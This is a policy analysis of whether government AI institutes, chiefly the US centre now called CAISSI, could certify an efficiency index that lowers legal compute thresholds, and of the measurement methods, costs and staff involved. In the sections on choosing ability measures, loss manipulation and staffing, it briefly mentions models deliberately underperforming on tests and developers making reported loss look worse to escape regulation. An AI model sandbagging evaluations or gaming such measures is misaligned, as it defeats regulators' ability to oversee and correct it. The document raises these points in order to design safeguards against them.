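# Government AI safety institutes as certifiers of compute-threshold indices

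## How an efficiency index would set compute thresholds, and what its custodian must do

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI model, or the company that trained it, becomes subject to legal duties. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication inside a chip. Training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a body of data, takes an enormous number of these operations. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP in California, New York and Illinois and 10^25 in the European Union, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 x 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so fifty thousand of them would need ten or eleven weeks to reach 10^26.

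Compute thresholds become outdated because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. A threshold that covered the most capable models in one year misses equally capable models a few years later. One remedy is to measure the efficiency gain and lower the threshold to match, much as governments raise pensions in line with a price index. This requires an efficiency index, a published figure for how many times less computation a given ability needs than it did in a base year. It also requires a custodian, a body responsible for calculating, certifying and revising the index. Certification here means an official statement of the index value that has legal effect.

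Some existing government bodies could plausibly serve as the index's custodian. The United States has a centre inside its standards agency, NIST, which was renamed from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI in June 2025 and to CAISSI in autumn 2026. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The European Commission has its AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

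### Why laws count operations, and why the count goes stale

Lawmakers count training computation because it is a convenient stand-in for what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the practice. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws. A developer can easily calculate the figure before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning trade secrets. Training computation also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold only as a first filter, with closer examination of the model deciding what safeguards it needs. The EU's law works roughly this way. A developer over the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and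 secure it against theft, but may argue that the model does not deserve the classification that triggers these duties.

A compute threshold can be crude and still useful if it is set at about the right level, but that level keeps changing as algorithmic efficiency, the ability gained per unit of computation, improves. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that published estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold. The effect is already visible at Anthropic. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A law that relied only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold would not cover these models.

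In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed lowering the compute threshold to cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 25 months of progress if the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and about 15 months if it falls sixfold. Anthropic acknowledges that the FLOP needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

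### The rule and a worked example

An indexed threshold replaces occasional cuts with a formula:

T(t) = T0 / E(t)

T0 is the starting threshold, E(t) is the efficiency index at time t, and T(t) is the threshold in force at that time. E is 1 in the base year. If the same ability later needs only a ninth of the computation, E is 9 and the threshold falls to a ninth of T0. If efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, E(t) = g^t, with t in years since the base year.

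This example uses a starting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and two possible growth rates, threefold and sixfold. Threefold is the bottom of Barnett's range, and sixfold is roughly the rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

| Years after the base year | Threshold if efficiency triples yearly | Threshold if it grows sixfold yearly | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | none |
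| 1 | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.7 x 10^25 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 2.8 x 10^24 | 4 times |
| 3 | 3.7 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^23 | 8 times |

The gap doubles every year because an error in the yearly rate compounds. Even a rate that is 10% too high puts the threshold off by 21% after two years and by about 60% after five. Thresholds set from the two ends of Barnett's range would be 400 times apart after two years.

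Suppose that, two years after the base year, a developer releases a model trained with 5 x 10^24 FLOP. If the custodian has certified threefold annual growth, the threshold is 1.1 x 10^25 and the developer has no duties under the law. If it has certified sixfold growth, the threshold is 2.8 x 10^24 and every duty applies, though the model is no more dangerous. The threshold would fall to the model's training compute after 20 months at sixfold growth and after almost 33 months at threefold growth. The developer therefore has good reason to hire experts and lawyers to attack the index, and its rivals have reason to defend it.

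If the threshold falls sixfold a year, it drops about 14% a month, so a company that fixes the size of a training run nine months before release will face a threshold nearly four times lower on release day. Counting FLOP was attractive partly because developers knew in advance whether the law applied. To keep that advantage, a statute would have to specify which day's threshold counts, and the start of training is the obvious choice.

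An indexed threshold is equivalent to a fixed threshold on effective compute, which is the computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with base-year methods. Effective compute is the training computation C multiplied by E(t), so a model whose C is greater than T0 / E(t) has an effective compute greater than T0. The example model has an effective compute of 4.5 x 10^25 FLOP under the slower index and 1.8 x 10^26 FLOP under the faster one.

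The equivalence holds only for a developer of average efficiency, however, because E(t) describes the industry as a whole. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). For a company that does, an industry-wide index lowers the threshold too slowly, so some of its models will fall below it.

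### Falling lines and rising lines

Many people who ask lawmakers to update a compute threshold want it to go up. They want a frontier-relative threshold, which the law sets in relation to the largest current models, for example at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and which therefore rises as runs grow. Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation grows about fourfold a year. If that pace continues and an indexed and a frontier-relative threshold both start at 10^26 FLOP, then after two years the frontier-relative threshold will have risen to 1.6 x 10^27, while the indexed one will have fallen to between 2.8 x 10^24 and 1.1 x 10^25. Two thresholds that both count as up to date would then differ by a factor of at least 140.

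The main argument for raising the threshold over time is that a fixed one would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, whereas a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would capture a steady 14 to 16 a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised a similar concern on 30 November 2026. He objected that a 10^25 threshold would sit about 100 times below leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP, and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress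 to have the US centre write a "dynamic definition" of frontier models and update it regularly. It cites efficiency gains as a reason, but its stated purpose is to keep the category small.

Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise depends on what the law is for, which is disputed. If the worry is a particular ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, that ability stays just as dangerous after newer models surpass it, so the threshold should fall as the ability takes less compute to achieve. If the worry is the unknown, regulators should watch the few models that go beyond anything yet tested, and the threshold should rise with them. An efficiency index serves only the first purpose. A threshold set relative to the frontier needs only a reliable record of the largest training runs, so a mandate to keep the definition of "frontier" current does not include certifying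 efficiency.

The indexed rule has its own weakness, because the risk from a given level of ability can change. Defences improve and people adapt, and officials may learn that models they feared are harmless. For these reasons Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. They also point out that cheaper training brings startups and academics within reach of the threshold, which can be an argument for raising it. At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 10^23 in under four years, and ten A100 chips could do that much computation in a year. A workable statute would probably need a minimum threshold, or a second condition on company size like the one in Anthropic's proposal.

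### What the custodian has to do

Under an indexed threshold, the custodian must choose which ability to measure, collect data, compute the index, publish it with an error range, revise it, and answer challenges, in that order.

The choice of ability largely determines how fast an efficiency index shows progress to be. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated how quickly the computation needed for a given accuracy at recognising images halved. With the same data and method throughout, the halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%. As yearly rates, these come to about 2.9-fold, 4.7-fold and roughly 250,000-fold. No legislator would accept the last as the basis for a threshold.

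For language models, there is also a choice between measuring pretraining loss and testing practical skill. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It changes smoothly and is easy to measure. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so an index built on loss would miss every gain from that stage. Skill tests relate more directly to the danger that lawmakers care about, but scores can jump suddenly, and Heim and Koessler warn that companies could design models to do badly on purpose.

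To collect data, the custodian must find out how much computation many models used and what ability they reached. Leading companies mostly keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that publishing even Anthropic's rough figure had a downside. A custodian that relies on public information alone will tend to learn of efficiency gains late, so its threshold will be too high. Training computation also needs a common definition. Heim and Koessler found no standard way of measuring it, and they disagreed with the EU law's drafters over whether to count the work done after pretraining.

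The custodian can compute the index statistically, by fitting a trend to models of equal ability and measuring how fast their computation falls. Publishing it raises a legal question that statistics cannot settle. If the estimate after two years is that E lies between 9 and 36, the law would still require a single number. The low end favours developers and the high end favours caution, while the geometric midpoint, 18, gives a threshold of 5.6 x 10^24 FLOP. The legislature should decide beforehand which point in the range to use, because a custodian that picks one each year is making policy.

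The custodian will have to revise the index because data on older models keep arriving. If it certifies threefold growth a year for two years and then finds that the true rate was sixfold, correcting the index immediately cuts the threshold to a quarter and brings companies that relied on the old figure under the law. The usual protection would be to apply revisions only to training runs that start afterwards, which would leave models already trained outside the law. The custodian's last duty, answering challenges, may take the most effort. The developer at 5 x 10^24 FLOP will want to see the data behind the index, much of which will be its competitors' secrets, so the custodian needs a procedure that lets an independent reviewer check the calculation without disclosing the inputs to the developer.

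### The three tests

Whether a given body could do all this comes down to its technical staff, its legal mandate and its political insulation.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that a good measure of effective compute might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI, but they advised against using it in regulation, partly because regulators might lack the expertise and the access to models to assess it. A custodian has adequate technical staff if its own employees can choose a defensible measure of ability, test models themselves, and rebuild the index from raw data without relying on a developer's result. It also needs enough of these employees that a few resignations would not stop publication.

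A legal mandate is a law that gives the body this job. The strongest kind names the custodian, lets it compel companies to supply training figures, gives the certified number legal effect, and sets out how to appeal. Permission to research AI measurement falls well short of this, and so do voluntary agreements with developers, who can withdraw when the number works against their interests. A mandate set by a minister's instruction is weaker than one set in statute because the next minister can change it.

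Political insulation means rules and practices that stop ministers, officials or companies from altering, delaying or suppressing a figure. A government eager to win a technological race may prefer a slow index, as may any company just under the threshold, while a large company that already bears the duties may want smaller rivals made subject to them too. A body passes if it publishes on a date fixed in advance, using a method it has already made public, and no one outside the technical team has to approve the number first. Its head should be hard to dismiss over a result, and its budget should not depend on the companies it measures. The best evidence of insulation is a record of publishing findings that its own government or a powerful developer disliked.

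## The measurements a custodian would have to certify

Published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from less than twofold to sixtyfold. Better data would reduce the part of that spread that comes from ordinary error, but not the part that comes from researchers measuring different things under the same name.

### Fixed targets and fitted curves

The simplest method is to fix a target and count the computation that successive techniques need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the best method matched AlexNet with 44 times less computation. The computation required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

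A fixed target suits an indexed threshold, and the calculation was easy to check because the models were small and their code was public. But legislators are not worried about software that recognises photographs as well as AlexNet did, and the later vision study showed that the result depends heavily on the target.

For language models, researchers have mostly worked backwards from models that developers had already trained. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss L, its error at predicting text, from its number of internal parameters N and the amount of text D in its training:

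L = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

L0 is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. The researchers then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a constant percentage each calendar year. If a 2022 model had a lower loss than its size would predict, they credited the difference to better methods. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and is the source of the commonly quoted "threefold" figure.

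The main weakness is that newer models also tend to use more training computation, so the fit can't easily separate the effect of date on the loss from the effect of computation. The data also stop in 2023 and cover only text prediction.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Two years later Ho and a partly different team changed the measure of ability. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and most are useful only briefly, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The team assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and solved for all the abilities and difficulties at once.

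Their next step was to relate ability C to training computation F:

C = k ln F + b

k is the gain in ability from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models that differed only in size. Three families had enough data, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing b's annual rise by k and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6 a year.

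The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on the slope k. It is fourfold with the slope from LLaMA 2 alone and twentyfold with the slope from LLaMA 3.1 alone. The researchers distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it, so they kept it in the average. Across the model families, the plausible range ran from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods for their size instead of the most capable models, they got a ninefold gain, with a range of 3 to 40. Either measure is a reasonable reading of "algorithmic progress", so a statute that used the phrase without defining it would leave the custodian to choose between them.

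The stakes are easy to see if each estimate sets an indexed threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Threshold after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7 | 3.5 x 10^25 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, text prediction | 2.8 | 1.3 x 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, LLaMA 2 slope | 4 | 6.3 x 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, average slope | 6 | 2.8 x 10^24 |
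| *A Rosetta Stone*, best methods for their size | 9 | 1.2 x 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, LLaMA 3.1 slope | 20 | 2.5 x 10^23 |
| Top of Barnett's range | 60 | 2.8 x 10^22 |

The choice between two families of Meta models changes the threshold by a factor of 25. Barnett drew the range in the last row from three separate publications on somewhat different questions, so a custodian could not treat it as a confidence interval.

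The benchmark method would be easier for a hostile expert witness to attack. Splitting one benchmark into two halves doubles its weight in the result, even though the models haven't changed. The 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, while lawmakers might be concerned with biology or hacking. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employed two of its five authors. That doesn't discredit the research, but it would come up on appeal if a rival fell just under the threshold.

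The method is also unreliable at detecting changes in the rate. In simulations, the researchers could detect a doubling in the rate of ability growth within two or three months, but the procedure also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations with steady growth. They recommended it as a prompt for further investigation, and a custodian could hardly use it to trigger a cut in the threshold.

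### The pretraining-loss record of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is guessing among at each step. Pachocki argued that developers should share their models' loss and build safety standards on it, though he acknowledged that publishing it would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

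METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on one fixed set of its own code, which it kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times faster.

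Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, lists the values. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. The November figure is for a model Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's curve therefore steepened by a factor of about 2.4, while OpenAI's steepened by a factor of seven. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different text, but an index built on one company's record would differ greatly from one built on the other's.

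Neither curve is an efficiency index, because a lower loss can come from better methods, a larger training run, or both, and a list of losses and dates does not separate these causes. To calculate efficiency from loss, the custodian would also need the training computation of every model on the curve and a measured relation between computation and loss for the older methods.

There are also doubts about the loss figures themselves. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that models break text into units in different ways, which changes the score. OpenAI changed its scheme between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, though he notes that OpenAI concedes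 its held-out text set is small.

Even if the figures are right, loss would miss a great deal, since it reflects only the first stage of training. On OpenAI's record, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they are almost three years apart. Kaplan gives a clearer example using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general ability score that applies the benchmark-joining method to current models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), yet their ability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A regulator who ranked these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although o1 and o3 are more able.

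In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate barely changed when he measured loss on code, web text or other material. If closed models behave the same way, which he does not claim to know, an index based on loss would miss around half of the progress a threshold is supposed to track.

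Loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan lists several ways a developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, such as changing how the last part of pretraining winds down or adding a second training objective. He raised this against capping loss, but the same incentive would exist under an indexed threshold, because a worse reported loss means a slower index and a higher threshold. Faking a poor score on general ability is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

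### Why public data cannot support a certified figure

Every method so far, apart from the loss curves, requires knowing how much computation was used to train the models it compares. For open models such as LLaMA, the developer publishes enough to work this out. For the leading closed models, outside researchers estimate it from clues such as chip purchases, prices and how fast the model answers.

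On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and that many took considerably less. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. 机器之心 also reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

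Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who estimates the size of training runs from public evidence, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 x 10^26 operations, using computing power equal to some 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Within a day, in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he cut his estimate of the computing power to about 25,000 chips' worth. To make the new figure fit the prices Anthropic charges, he also had to change his guesses about the model's size, the amount of text per parameter, how busy the chips were, and the number format. Chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an estimator who knew exactly which chips were used and for how many weeks could still be wrong by a factor of two.

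Nesov's first estimate was careful but wrong, because different combinations of four or five unknowns can match all the public evidence. Anthropic's statement does not settle these unknowns, since it covers "most" models without saying which. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26.

An error of this kind biases the index when it affects some years more than others. Suppose a developer disclosed that its base-year model took 9 x 10^25 FLOP to train, and outsiders estimate that an equally capable model from a later year took 3 x 10^25. The custodian would certify an index of 3, which lowers a threshold of 10^26 to 3.3 x 10^25. If the later model really took 10^25, the index should be 9 and the threshold 1.1 x 10^25. Any developer whose training compute falls between the two thresholds would escape duties it should have had. The error would cancel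 if every estimate were too high by the same factor, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they are.

Deciding what counts toward a model's total training compute is also difficult. Some developers train a model partly on text that a larger model wrote, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out models distilled from larger ones because their own training figures understate the computation that went into them. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining an existing model and release the result under a new name. Whether the second release's total includes the first one's computation is a question for the statute, and if the index and the threshold treated it differently, they would be in different units.

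Private access can fill some of these gaps, though with limits on what the public can check. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to internal information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and it would apply with more force to an efficiency index, whose inputs record how well each company's methods work, so a custodian would need a legal right to the data.

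### Retraining old and new methods side by side

A custodian could avoid much of this by generating its own data. In a controlled retraining experiment, it would train one model with a base-year recipe (the model design, training procedure and mix of data) and another with a current recipe, using the same amount of computation for each. Any difference in ability would then come from the recipe.

The experiment gives a gap in ability, and the custodian has to convert that gap into computation. If the formula C = k ln F + b holds with the same k for both recipes, and Δ is the gap between them, the efficiency gain is

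E = exp(Δ / k)

Suppose the gap is 0.3 on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The new recipe is then 6 times as efficient if k is 0.168, 4.5 times if k is 0.20, and 12 times if k is 0.12. The custodian would therefore have to measure k within the same experiment, by running the old recipe at several sizes. A 10% error in k would still leave the sixfold estimate anywhere from about 5 to 7.3.

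A custodian can estimate E by training both recipes with equal computation and using a measured slope. This takes far less computation than training the old recipe at ever larger sizes until it matches the new one. If E is 36, matching a new model trained on 10^25 FLOP would take 3.6 x 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, more than any statute's threshold.

The gain may differ with scale, a weakness that the formula does not show. Some techniques help only large models, and others help small models but lose their effect at larger scales. Ho and colleagues raised the possibility that efficiency improves faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but lacked the data to test this. In the formula, the new recipe would then have a steeper slope than the old one. If its k is 10% higher, E grows with the tenth root of the computation, so an experiment at 10^23 FLOP would understate the gain at 10^25 by a factor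 of about 1.6, and one at 10^21 would understate it by a factor of about 2.5. Small experiments are cheap, so a custodian with little money would be drawn to the scale where its result is least relevant to the law.

Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a copy of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, to a set loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The record is open, and anyone can rerun it. But *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* cautions that such training may differ substantially from frontier pretraining, and that the record includes only the ideas that worked. The contest also rewards speed on particular chips, so part of each improvement comes from better use of the hardware, which leaves the FLOP count unchanged.

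A custodian also needs a source for the new recipe. If it retrains with published methods, its index will reflect only those methods. The best methods are secret, and they matter. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some suspect it lacked the other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. The later stage of training is even harder to copy. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns after pretraining. A government laboratory has no equivalent.

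Developers, however, already run these comparisons themselves. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the big companies use a lot of computation to find out which training recipes work best, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has said that such tests are essential before a long and costly run. The best data for an efficiency index are probably in those companies' experiment logs. A custodian could require each developer to report its own side-by-side results, and spot-check them by retraining models at moderate scale. Whether it could compel the reports would depend on its legal mandate.

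### What retraining would cost

An H100, one of the chips known as accelerators, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Sustaining half that rate, 5 x 10^14, is reasonably good for a training run. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP takes 2 x 10^8 seconds on one chip, or about 56,000 accelerator-hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a hundred times as many.

H100s rented for roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, depending on the provider and contract length. The table uses $3, and a $1 change in that price changes every cost by a third.

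| Training run | Accelerator-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Chips needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 56,000 | $170,000 | 25 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 560,000 | $1.7 million | 250 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 million | $17 million | 2,500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 56 million | $170 million | 25,000 |

A single run is weak evidence because results vary by chance. A modest design would train both recipes at four sizes between 10^22 and 3 x 10^23 FLOP, with three runs of each to measure that variation. This would take 2.6 x 10^24 FLOP and cost about $4.4 million. To check whether the gain holds at scale, the custodian would add one pair of runs at 10^25 FLOP for $33 million, bringing the total to about $38 million. The result at scale would be the least certain, since this budget doesn't cover repeating those runs.

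The actual cost would be higher. Engineers have to tune each recipe at each size, because a badly tuned old recipe makes the new one look better than it is, and large runs fail and have to be restarted. The costs also recur, though the custodian needs to do the base-year runs only once if it keeps the models and test results.

These sums are small for a developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At that pace, the whole $38 million programme equals a little over eight hours of the company's spending. The programme would be a major expense for a government centre with a small budget, such as the American one, and a legislature would have to fund it specifically.

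### The people it would take

The experiments should be run by people who have trained large models before, because much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, such as how to tell whether a poor result comes from the recipe or a bad setting, or when to abandon a run on 2,500 chips. Separate teams should handle the old and new recipes, so that one person's skill or preference does not decide the comparison. With three people on each team and two more to keep the computing cluster running, the work requires eight people.

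Another four would build and run the tests of ability, replace benchmarks as models saturate them, and look for models that underperform on purpose. The statisticians would estimate k, attach a realistic error range, and defend both under cross-examination. Four statisticians is a reasonable number, since two should rebuild the index from raw data without seeing the first pair's work.

Auditors, the least obvious group, would check developers' reports of training computation. They would need to read a data centre's job records and recognise when part of a run is missing or filed under another name. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a database in which each company would record all its computing work, including the chip type, chip-hours, user and model for each entry. They designed it to verify a slowdown in AI research, and they argue that the basic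 version would not withstand a company that wanted to cheat. With further safeguards, they think the error could stay at around 6%. An error of that size in a developer's FLOP count would be far smaller than the gap between fourfold and twentyfold, so good auditing would remove one large source of doubt but would not settle the choice of slope. If two auditors can cover three developers, a regime with twelve developers needs eight.

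Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes an arrangement that could make certification easier. The company plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to monitor measures including how it divides its computation. But this is a voluntary plan by one company, and an index needs the same access at every company it covers.

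In total, the custodian would need two dozen specialists, not counting lawyers, security staff and managers. The eight who can train large models would be the hardest to hire. Research engineers at the leading American laboratories could expect salaries of $300,000 or more in 2025, plus shares, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Statisticians and auditors earn much less. If the eight earned $400,000 each and the other sixteen $200,000, salaries would come to $6.4 million a year, about a sixth of the price of the retraining programme. A legislature could find that money more easily than it could persuade a civil service to pay it, because the specialists would earn more than the officials supervising them. Even those salaries would be at the low end of the industry's pay, and the custodian would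 be auditing its recruits' former employers.

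## The US centre's names, legal basis, money and staff

The US centre is the obvious American candidate for custodian because it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its staff already test leading AI models. But no statute establishes it, it receives only about $15 million a year, and it has had three names since 2023.

### Three names in three years

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its purpose was to define the risks of AI systems and advise on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its staff access to new models before release. By the end of that year, its staff and their British counterparts had jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

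On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", the trade publication CIO Dive reported, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the core mission would continue under a new name, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

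Two people familiar with the centre said in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its public work changed more, as its published evaluations came to focus on Chinese models. Its list of tasks also grew when the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen, by the count in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, including research on measurement itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the plan only recommends these tasks.

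On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the order that led to the centre's latest name. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The official reason is that the old term implies that the tools merely copy human thinking, according to a White House fact sheet cited in Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). By the next afternoon, NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) within a month, since FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it on 28 October as "recently renamed".

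This second renaming barely touched the mission. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is still industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and research. Its staff seek voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. They compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones. They also represent the United States against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, reproduced the June 2025 list of these tasks. Apart from the switch from AI to SI, one visible difference is that the newer version's item on voluntary standards no longer mentions NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

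The order could still affect a custodian if it leads to a new definition of AI. For now, SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording, so the centre's earlier agreements with companies should stand. But Stanciuc reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline was 28 November. A narrower definition could reduce the number of models that a federal threshold covers, even if the threshold stayed the same.

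### What the centre can require of companies

The centre's authority comes from NIST's general powers and from the Commerce Secretary's instructions. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 lets NIST support research on measuring AI and help develop voluntary standards, but it predates the centre and does not mention it. Lutnick set the centre's tasks in an announcement, which a later secretary could withdraw just as easily. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

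Companies give the centre their models voluntarily. It signed agreements first with OpenAI and Anthropic and later with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, staff test models before release and do research with the companies. NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three newer agreements and gave no explanation.

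These agreements concern what a finished model can do. NIST's public descriptions of them do not cover training computation or comparisons of training recipes, the records needed for an efficiency index.

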